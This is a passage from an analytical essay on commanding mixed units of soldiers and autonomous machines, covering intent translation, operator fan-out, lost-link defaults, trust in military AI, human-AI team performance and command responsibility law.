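If people and machines share a single statement of intent, the commander writes it once, they cannot receive conflicting versions, and nobody has to learn a new format. The orchestrator prize is meant to deliver roughly this. Language models are also improving quickly, and Shattuck's results suggest that the human standard for acting on intent is not very high.

Soldiers and machines need different things from a commander's intent. Soldiers need a paragraph short enough to remember under fire, with a purpose they can still pursue if they abandon the plan, while an autonomous breacher needs widths, distances, rankings and a default. An order that included all of these details would be too long for the platoon, but one that omitted them would leave the software to supply the missing values.

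Even if the commander speaks only one order, the language model has to turn it into fields, weights and limits before the breacher can move. The result is a second statement of the order, and someone should read it because this translation is where the bridge gets left out.

Two linked statements of intent are therefore better. The commander writes the one for people, which takes precedence. Software drafts the machine's version from it, and an officer approves the result. The software takes standing limits from a library of plays, so the staff need to check only what is particular to this mission. Each entry in the machine's version should cite the phrase or standing rule it came from. Corrections to the machine's version should also be carried back to the commander's. If drafting the breacher's limits reminds someone of the bridge, the platoon's order should mention it too, since a tired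 platoon leader might have missed the trucks.

The link matters most when the plan changes. If the tanks are an hour late, the commander can tell the platoon, "Hold until the tanks are ready," and they will understand that the 0430 deadline no longer applies. But the breacher's order includes that deadline in both the goal state and a reporting threshold. Unless the software traces both entries back to the tanks and changes them, the breacher will still fire its charge by 0430, showing the enemy where to aim before the tanks are ready.

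## How many machines one commander can direct, and what happens when links fail

A commander may be too busy to send a machine a new deadline, or the machine may be unable to receive it. Both problems grow as a unit adds machines, because each machine takes some of the commander's attention and depends on a link that the enemy may jam. Researchers call the number of machines that one person can direct effectively at once *fan-out*.

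### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

> fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a supply robot can drive for 120 seconds before it needs help (its neglect time), and helping it takes 20 seconds. While it drives, the commander can help six others, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one commander can direct, is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. A robot steered by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. This is why most ground robots in Ukraine still need an operator each.

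Several machines can need help at once, however. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time a machine spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem.

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from 7 to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4.

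Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation in which 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. When they included the waits, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. People's failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

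More help from the software did not always shorten the waits. One version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Even with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 per cent. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

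The commander of a mixed unit also has people to lead. If human subordinates take up half of each 140-second cycle in the first example, 70 seconds remain, which is enough for 3.5 machines. Including the 20-second waits reduces that to 2. Even this may be too many, because Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit allows 98 busy seconds per cycle. After 70 seconds with people, the commander has 28 left, enough for 1.4 machines.

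People don't need attention on a schedule either. A lieutenant reporting casualties may need the commander for two uninterrupted minutes, and by the end of the call all seven robots in the example could be waiting.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula suits identical machines doing separate jobs. Olsen and Goodrich note that more robots may add nothing if there are only two targets to reach or the robots get in each other's way. The operator also has to remember what each robot is doing and what it can do, so interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots. Designers can increase neglect time by making a robot slower, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but in combat this would also keep it in the enemy's sight for longer.

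Neglect time depends partly on the person. Someone who distrusts a robot will step in sooner, whether or not it needs help. A robot may also be in trouble without showing it, for example when it drives quickly and smoothly into a dead end. In an underground robotics competition described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), the designers wanted the robots to need very little supervision, but the supervisor found that they sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. Conversely, false alarms waste the operator's time, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) criticise the standard measure for ignoring them in *ON THE REDEFINITION OF FAN OUT METRIC FOR HUMAN ROBOT INTERACTIONS*.

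The formula also treats every late response alike. Leaving a supply robot stuck for a minute may do no harm, but an armed robot heading towards friendly soldiers needs attention at once. A commander responsible for both needs more spare time than the average figures suggest.

The number of machines a commander directs can also change during battle. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and reported the colour of one that vanished. When the swarm shrank slightly, they tended to find the task harder than if it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by eight drones at once, they became less accurate. A commander who has just lost two drones may therefore find the work little easier at first, and one who receives eight more may start missing things. But spotting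 a missing drone is a job for software, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, and giving the drones new tasks might affect people differently. The researchers also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because the limit depends heavily on the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The simplest way to exceed these limits is to give one order to many machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme on swarms of small air and ground robots in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the commanders of one such swarm at the programme's last field exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

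The swarm commander stood in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them on a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander chose tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and software could pick nearby robots with suitable cameras. The robots then planned their own routes. The team also prepared mission plans that the commander could start in stages. Oregon State University reports that Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

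Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measures such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Roughly every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue. Over 12 shifts, about 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can direct such a swarm.

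Overload was more common when the commander was in a hurry. On a day with distinguished visitors, the team tried to get all 91 of its real robots moving immediately and keep them moving. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent after they left.

The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. The team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, but the system still wasn't working, and the commander was struggling to get orders through. The number of robots had little to do with the overload. An army that sizes its crews for normal operation may therefore have too few people when the network fails.

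Having people near the robots added to the commander's workload. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose which robots to send. In some shifts, it assigned both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. In a mixed unit, soldiers would be near the machines all the time.

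Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated vehicles. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes and 103 vehicles, some of them simulated, during the rest of the shift, so the figure of 100 doesn't mean that 100 real robots were active at once. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from average values in a model of a different supervisory task. This could have hidden some overload, because the job depends heavily on sight. Stress, however, seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

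Other people also kept the swarm going by watching for danger, running the network and changing the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander talked to these people but had no soldiers to lead in a fight.

The study does show that group orders can leave a commander with fewer things to track. The plan that opened the visitors' day contained eight tactics, so the commander initially had eight activities to track instead of 91 robots. This advantage shrank whenever robots blocked one another or the commander had to select them individually. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, tested with the aim of letting one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

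Splitting the work between commanders also helps. In the last shift, two commanders shared the robots by dividing their part of the town into west and east. The one whose workload the researchers measured never reached overload. But neither could see the orders the other was preparing, so they had to coordinate by talking when both began sending robots to the east. Platoon leaders who share a company's machines would face the same problem, and they probably wouldn't be in the same room.

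### Pilots and drone crews in 2026

Crews in current trials direct far fewer machines. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of one, a YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave it high-level directives, as Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The pilot directed only one drone, but was also flying the single-seat F-22. In a real fight, the drone would have to operate by itself during the pilot's busiest moments.

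The air force has chosen the F-22 as the first crewed jet to direct these drones, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the drones are taking part in their biggest evaluation so far.

Ukraine has gone further because it is short of people. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one operator in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, can run five bomber drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. The ministry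 says the technology helped the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month.

People often call such systems swarms, as Fink and Westlake's *NATO Drones* (2026) does in urging NATO to follow Ukraine's example. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the war's most overused words, which people apply even to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. The label matters less to a commander than which parts of the mission still need a person.

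In the ministry's system, those are the last few minutes of each flight. Suppose a flight lasts 30 minutes and the operator flies the last three by hand. The formula gives a fan-out of 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10, but only if the drones arrive at least three minutes apart. If five arrive together, the last one has to circle for 12 minutes, using up its battery. Staggered take-offs help prevent this, though wind or a detour can bring the drones back together. The whole group also depends on one operator, who is an attractive target.

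### Jammed, slow and narrow links

All these figures depend on a working link. Jamming, delay and low bandwidth each change what a commander can delegate.

When jamming cuts the link, a machine can use only the orders and limits it already has. A machine that needs an operator's approval to fire (a human in the loop) must then hold fire, but one that may fire unless the operator objects (a human on the loop) can still fire, because the enemy's jamming has also blocked the veto. Commanders should therefore rely on a veto only for actions they would allow without one.

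Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the operator. The Modern War Institute reports that these cables now litter treetops in parts of Ukraine. DARPA has tried to make aircraft less dependent on a link to the operator. In its CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials took place without communications or GPS, according to *GURU* (2026).

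Delay is easier to overlook because the link still seems to work. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to neglect, since a machine waiting for a message has to operate without direction until it arrives. A ground robot moving at two metres per second travels six metres during a three-second delay, which is too far for anyone to steer it round a ditch. The operator can still choose a point for it to drive to, provided the robot can stop by itself. Delay also shortens the time an operator has to veto an action. If the operator has 30 seconds to object and messages take 10 seconds each way, only 10 seconds remain for the decision.

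When bandwidth is low, an officer may be able to approve an attack without being able to see the target, because a link that is much too slow for video can still carry a few words. Strachan imagines a way round this under water, with three uncrewed vehicles investigating an intruder. One races to a cable on the seabed to send back pictures, then uses sound to pass on the officer's order to strike. This works because a relay point is already in place. Without one, the commander should delegate only what a short text report can describe well enough. "Track blocked, detour adds four minutes" is probably sufficient for a supply run, but "vehicle identified as hostile" leaves out the evidence a person would want to check.

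### What a machine does when it loses contact

Commanders can choose among four main defaults for a machine that hears nothing:

| Default | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Soldiers are close by, or the machine carries explosives | It blocks the route or becomes an easy target |
| Return | The machine has information to deliver, or the link is better to the rear | It leads the enemy to its operators or surprises friendly soldiers |
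| Continue | The task is short and the orders are unlikely to change | It carries out an order that the commander has cancelled |
| Widen its own authority | Waiting could cost a life and the commander has marked the limit as flexible | The enemy can gain by jamming it |

Whether halting is the safest response to a lost link depends on where the machine is. A robot that stops in the only lane through a minefield may trap the tanks behind it, and a drone cannot stop in mid-air for long. Returning suits reconnaissance, because finding a target is of little use if the drone cannot report it. In the Modern War Institute's imagined example, the drone heads back to where it lost contact and then towards its operator until it can transmit. An enemy could follow it to the operator, so a rendezvous point some distance away would be better.

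Letting a machine continue its task after the link fails is the option closest to ordinary mission command. But a human subordinate who has lost radio contact may notice from events nearby that the plan has changed. A machine may lack the sensors or knowledge to notice this, so its permission to continue should expire. Widening the machine's authority is the riskiest option. Saving a casualty may sometimes justify it, but an armed machine should not gain more freedom to use force because someone has jammed its radio.

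Commanders can combine these defaults. A supply robot might continue for five minutes to the next patch of cover, wait there for ten, and then return. It should halt whenever a person steps in front of it. A machine carrying an unexploded charge needs a separate rule, because bringing the charge back to the platoon could be worse than leaving it in place.

While the machines are out of contact, the commander has to remember which rules they follow in order to work out where they are. This is very hard if seven robots follow seven different rules. It is usually better for all the machines on one kind of task to follow the same rule, even if it is slightly worse for some of them.

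The commander may also regain contact with every machine at once. If seven robots each need 20 seconds of attention, the last will wait two minutes for its turn. The fan-out formula averages over time, so it doesn't account for this rush. Software can reduce the rush by putting urgent requests first and letting machines that are still within their orders carry on.

### Who has to hear what

The commander needs to know when a machine requires a decision, fails, finishes its task or detects something that affects the plan. Routine reports soon become a burden, since seven robots that each report every 30 seconds send the commander 14 messages a minute. The OFFSET interface played sounds for important events, such as the loss of a robot, and gave a spoken alert when a tactic failed. Each robot's icon showed its battery level, current task and connection.

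Connection status matters because silence can mean either that all is well or that the machine has lost contact. Each machine should send a brief signal at regular intervals, and the display should show how old its last known position is. On the windy day at Fort Campbell, the commander launched a mission while the display was receiving no data from the robots. Some of the older drones began to fall from the sky. Team members urged the commander to call the drones back, but this was impossible until the data returned. People near the machines may notice a failure first, so they need a way to report it and, where possible, to stop the machine themselves.

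Soldiers near a robot need warnings directly from it, because a message relayed through headquarters may arrive too late if the robot is about to reverse or fire. A short-range signal can also keep working when the long-range link has failed. A horn or flashing light would give away the platoon's position at night, so a tone in an earpiece may be better. If the robot cannot warn the people around it, it should not start any action that could hurt them.

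At Fort Campbell, people handled much of this by voice. They checked that everyone was clear before a launch, and a team member who had to walk among the drones waited until many had landed. A platoon under fire will have less time for such checks and may be unable to keep everyone away from the machines.

Soldiers also need to know when a machine's orders change. Suppose a robotic breacher is due to fire its charge at 0425, and at 0420 the platoon leader confirms that everyone is in cover. The tanks are late, so headquarters tells the breacher to wait until 0455, but nobody tells the platoon. When there has been no explosion by 0430, the platoon leader assumes that the charge has failed and sends two engineers to look at it. Her earlier confirmation is still in the breacher's software, so it has permission to fire at 0455 even if the engineers are beside the charge.

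The breacher interpreted its new deadline correctly, so better translation of the order would not have prevented this. The new order should have gone to her as well as to the breacher, and it should have cancelled her earlier confirmation. The breacher should then have waited until she acknowledged the change and confirmed again that everyone was in cover. Numbering each order would let her check that she and the breacher are working from the same one.

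If jamming prevents her from replying, the breacher should hold its charge, even if this delays the tanks, and report to her over the short-range link that the charge is still live. Other units also need to know about some changes. A robot that returns unexpectedly in the dark may pass soldiers who have never seen it and have only a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. They should know its return route before it sets out, because the failure that sends it back may also prevent anyone from warning them.

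## Whether people rely on machines rightly, and whether mixed teams do better

A commander must decide how far to believe a robot's reports. People sometimes trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias, and sometimes reject its output when they should believe it, which is called algorithm aversion.

Aversion to automation can be just as deadly as automation bias, though armies worry more about the bias. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes trust in teams of people and AI as more fragile than trust among people, because it also depends on how reliable and transparent the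 system is.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and said whether each was friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds a teammate then offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers presented the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

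The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers counted a switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias. They looked only at the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The rate was 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians. The number of rounds suggests that these rates include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

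Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, but the aversion figures are probably much too high. People counted as following advice only if they switched answers, so a cadet who was already right and heard the AI agree seems to count as having rejected the advice. If about half of the advice was right, a rate of 44.4 per cent of all rounds means that cadets were counted as rejecting right advice nearly nine times in ten. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so they can't have needed to change their answers that often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

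Cadets may have missed roughly three in ten of the AI's mistakes despite their low rate of automation bias, because some had already made the same mistake themselves. If they were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, then for every 100 wrong recommendations, about 77 cadets would have started with the right answer and about 8 of them would have given it up, leaving 69. This is a rough estimate, and the real share missed may be higher because practice had no time limit.

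The cadets also had an advantage that many operators lack, since they committed to an answer before hearing the AI's. An officer who opens a list of targets that software has already ranked has no earlier answer of their own to defend. In his podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko describes an exercise in which one group from a war-college class planned without AI, a second used it to check for omissions, and a third used it from the start. He says the comparison showed how much students needed their own experience to recognise bad output, but he gives no scores.

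Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains why cadets did better than civilians. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) states this more firmly than the experiment allows, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, who all attend an American academy, whereas the civilians came from countries including Sweden and China. The civilians also did the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and averaged 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing. Taking advice is sensible for people who cannot do a task themselves, but the gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores.

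The cadets were also volunteers. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. The survey took about 12 minutes, and wrong answers put no lives at risk. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

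### What officers and cadets say they would trust

Surveys can reach officers who would be hard to bring into a laboratory. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once to measure how much each matters. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in each. He got nearly 100 usable responses, according to his earlier *Trust but verify* (2024).

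He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). The clearest effects were these:

| Feature of the technology | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
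| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Most civilian casualties | Fewest civilian casualties | −0.31 |

Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. Their trust depended little on whether the system worked on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia adopted it.

Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, but most average trust scores were above the neutral point of 0.5. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59. Trust fell below neutral, to 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian casualties. The descriptions told officers how precise the technology was and how many people it would harm. A commander has to guess these things, so the experiment shows what officers want from a machine but doesn't test how well they can judge whether a machine provides it. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI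 in strategic decisions, though the scenario concerned technology that army forces use in battle. He notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

A month later Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. He found that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

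According to a later article by Lushenko, his 2024 study with Sparrow, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, found that cadets did not endorse leaving decisions entirely to machines. Lushenko said in the podcast that training could raise cadets' trust in minotaur teams to about the level of their current trust in AI for strategic decisions. Training could therefore increase their support for minotaur teams without making the machines any better at command.

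*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports a 2019 Australian survey of more than 800 trainee officers about deploying in a team with robots. Reluctance grew when the robot could make decisions about force. If a human controlled every function, 3.3 per cent were unwilling to some degree, and about 6 per cent were unwilling if the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a set area, 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing.

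Reluctance became widespread when the robot could use lethal force independently. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would then refuse to deploy, but their figures are 48.2 per cent in the army, 50 per cent in the air force and 41.9 per cent in the navy, or about 47 per cent when weighted by group size. A later chapter on the survey, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka's *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (2025), argues that these trainees' views are especially important because they will be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically. But the answers predate the ground robots in Ukraine and the current generation of AI, so they may no longer describe young officers' views.

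### Trusting a machine and relying on it well

Correct reliance on a machine depends on matching trust to its performance in each situation, which a general question about trust cannot measure. Two lieutenants might both rate their trust in a supply robot at four out of five. One lets it drive itself on roads, where it rarely fails, and has a soldier steer it through mud. The other does the reverse, and so relies on the robot incorrectly despite giving the same rating.

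The West Point experiment shows the same gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and civilians' was 0.59, yet civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Individual views of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Cadets were more excited about AI than civilians were, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

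Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, meaning that cadets adjust their trust to a system's likely accuracy. This habit is sensible if test results are reported honestly, but it didn't help in this experiment because the "thoroughly tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer whose supplier exaggerates its test results would have the same problem.

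People also use systems they do not trust. The Australian National University's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026) summarises Lushenko's account of a "trust paradox", in which people endorse military AI despite limited trust because they expect it to bring benefits. Soldiers may also use a targeting tool they distrust because their commander requires it. Galliott and Wyatt's trainees hesitated over some descriptions that would also fit weapons already in service, such as remotely operated turrets, but Galliott and Wyatt doubt that the trainees would refuse to deploy with those weapons.

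*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) finds a related fault in the centaur image. It presents human and machine as one creature, but people trust an extension of themselves differently from something that can act independently. The paper instead describes people as handlers, who must manage a machine with judgement and care. A dog handler, for example, learns how a particular dog behaves near traffic and keeps it on a lead there, rather than asking whether dogs in general deserve trust.

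### When teams beat their members

Even with perfect calibration, a human or a machine might do better alone than the two do together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

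| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Adding AI helped people, but on average the team did worse than either the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. As in centaur chess, the human made the team worse once the machine was stronger.

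Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at each of several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. This skill was important because the human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

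Results varied widely around these averages, and few of the tasks resembled command. Teams did worse than their better member when they had to choose between set options (−0.27), but seemed to do slightly better when they had to create something (+0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). Deciding whether to fire is a choice between set options, while drafting a plan is closer to creative work. This favours using AI to help staff draft plans over using it to recommend targets for approval. But in the US Air Force's recent experiments, software produced workable strike plans far more reliably than people did, and teams tend to lose their advantage when the machine is that much stronger.

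### What better AI does to the centaur

A simple calculation shows why the human's job gets harder. Suppose an officer classifies 80 per cent of targets correctly as friendly or hostile, and that the officer and the machine make unrelated mistakes. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be right, and the officer decides which. For every 1,000 targets:

| Machine's accuracy | Only the officer is right | Only the machine is right | Share of disagreements the officer must settle correctly to beat the better partner |
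|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | More than 63% |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | More than 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | More than 69% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | More than 96% |

The team gains most when the officer and the machine are about equally good. If the machine is 99 per cent accurate, the officer can correct it on at most eight targets, and wrongly overruling it eight times in 198 would cancel that gain. If the officer always sided with the machine, the team would only match the machine's score.

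The officer may also become less vigilant as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators who have watched a machine be right for months will find it hard to spot its rare errors.

Centaur command can still be worthwhile in some circumstances despite this calculation. The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but an army might accept several missed targets to save one friendly helicopter. It also assumes that the officer and the machine make unrelated mistakes. The officer adds even less if a decoy fools both, but much more if the officer has just heard on the radio that a friendly patrol is in the area and the machine lacks that information. The best reason to keep a person in the decision is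 therefore that the person has information the machine lacks, and an operator who sees only the data the software uses is much less useful.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should take part in a decision, if no legal or ethical reason requires it, when simply following a more accurate AI would improve the result. Armies do have such reasons. If law or government policy requires a human decision, the machine cannot decide alone, so the relevant comparison is between the team and an unaided human, and the team usually does better. But supporters of centaur command should then defend the human as a moral or legal safeguard who may make decisions somewhat less accurate, and stop promising that the team will outperform both the human and the AI working alone.

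Vaccaro and colleagues propose giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts in advance, and their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. Dividing work this way in a mixed unit might mean that software chooses a robot's route while the commander decides where it may go and whether the trip is worth the risk. That is closer to directing machines by intent than to approving each of their actions.

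AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so it probably now outperforms people on more of the tasks in the meta-analysis than it did then. People can improve too, but a newer analysis suggests that most of the experiments gave them little chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, without practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned whether each answer was right.

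Teams tended to do better with such feedback, though the evidence was tentative. The difference was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better than that member (+0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero. An explanation can sound convincing whether or not it is correct, and people need to see the results to learn which explanations to believe. Berger and colleagues caution that none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

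They also note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, and both are common in war. A commander soon finds out whether a supply robot arrived, but may not learn for months, if ever, whether the people in a building that the software marked as hostile really were hostile. Officers will therefore have to learn a targeting system's weaknesses mostly in exercises, where the instructors know the right answers.

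### Leading people and machines at once

None of these experiments tested a commander leading people and machines together under stress. The cadets worked alone, the war-college officers rated descriptions, and in most of the meta-analysis experiments one person received advice from one system. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell were under real pressure at times, but they led no troops.

Such designs leave out problems that arise in mixed units. The cadets received advice from an AI or a human analyst, never from both about the same aircraft. In a mixed unit, a drone's data may indicate that a farmhouse is empty while a scout reports someone moving inside. If the company commander trusts the drone's data, the scout may conclude that she gives his reports little weight and report less next time. Lushenko also points to research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they have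 watched others use it, so a platoon may copy its lieutenant's reliance on a machine without knowing why she relies on it.

Armies could test much of this in a field exercise. Company commanders would lead real platoons and robots for several days, with little sleep and an opposing force jamming their radios. The organisers would plant errors in reports from both scouts and drones, and record which ones each commander caught and how long it took. The same commanders would also fight comparable battles without robots, and others in which the software chose the targets. Observers should also count the soldiers' calls that went unanswered while the commander was checking a machine, because a team that identifies every target correctly may still be slow to help its wounded.

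## Who answers when a machine in the unit does wrong

Even a well-rehearsed unit will sometimes kill the wrong people. Within an army the commander answers for it, as General Votel did for the Yemen raid. This accountability can end a career, and it works the same way whether a soldier or a robot fired. But a criminal court has to find a person who broke the law with a guilty state of mind, and when a machine picked the target there may be no such person.

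### Command responsibility, element by element

Command responsibility is the legal rule that makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she failed to prevent or punish. War crimes tribunals developed it, particularly after the Second World War, and prosecutors often fall back on it when they cannot prove that a leader took part directly. The best-known modern version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor has to prove that the accused:

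- was the superior of the people who committed the crime
- had effective control over them
- knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to
- failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a weapon can be a subordinate. They have in mind software that chooses and attacks targets inside computer networks. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that a weapon cannot be a subordinate.

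Spadaro disagrees with Buchan and Tsagourias from the first element on. They reason that soldiers count as subordinates because they work within an organised system of command and control, which limits their independence, and that autonomous weapons work within the same system. Commanders direct the weapons by technical means and the soldiers by personal and institutional ones. Spadaro argues that the relation between superior and subordinate has to be between two people, because an officer who delegates authority passes it to someone who can also bear responsibility, which a weapon cannot do.

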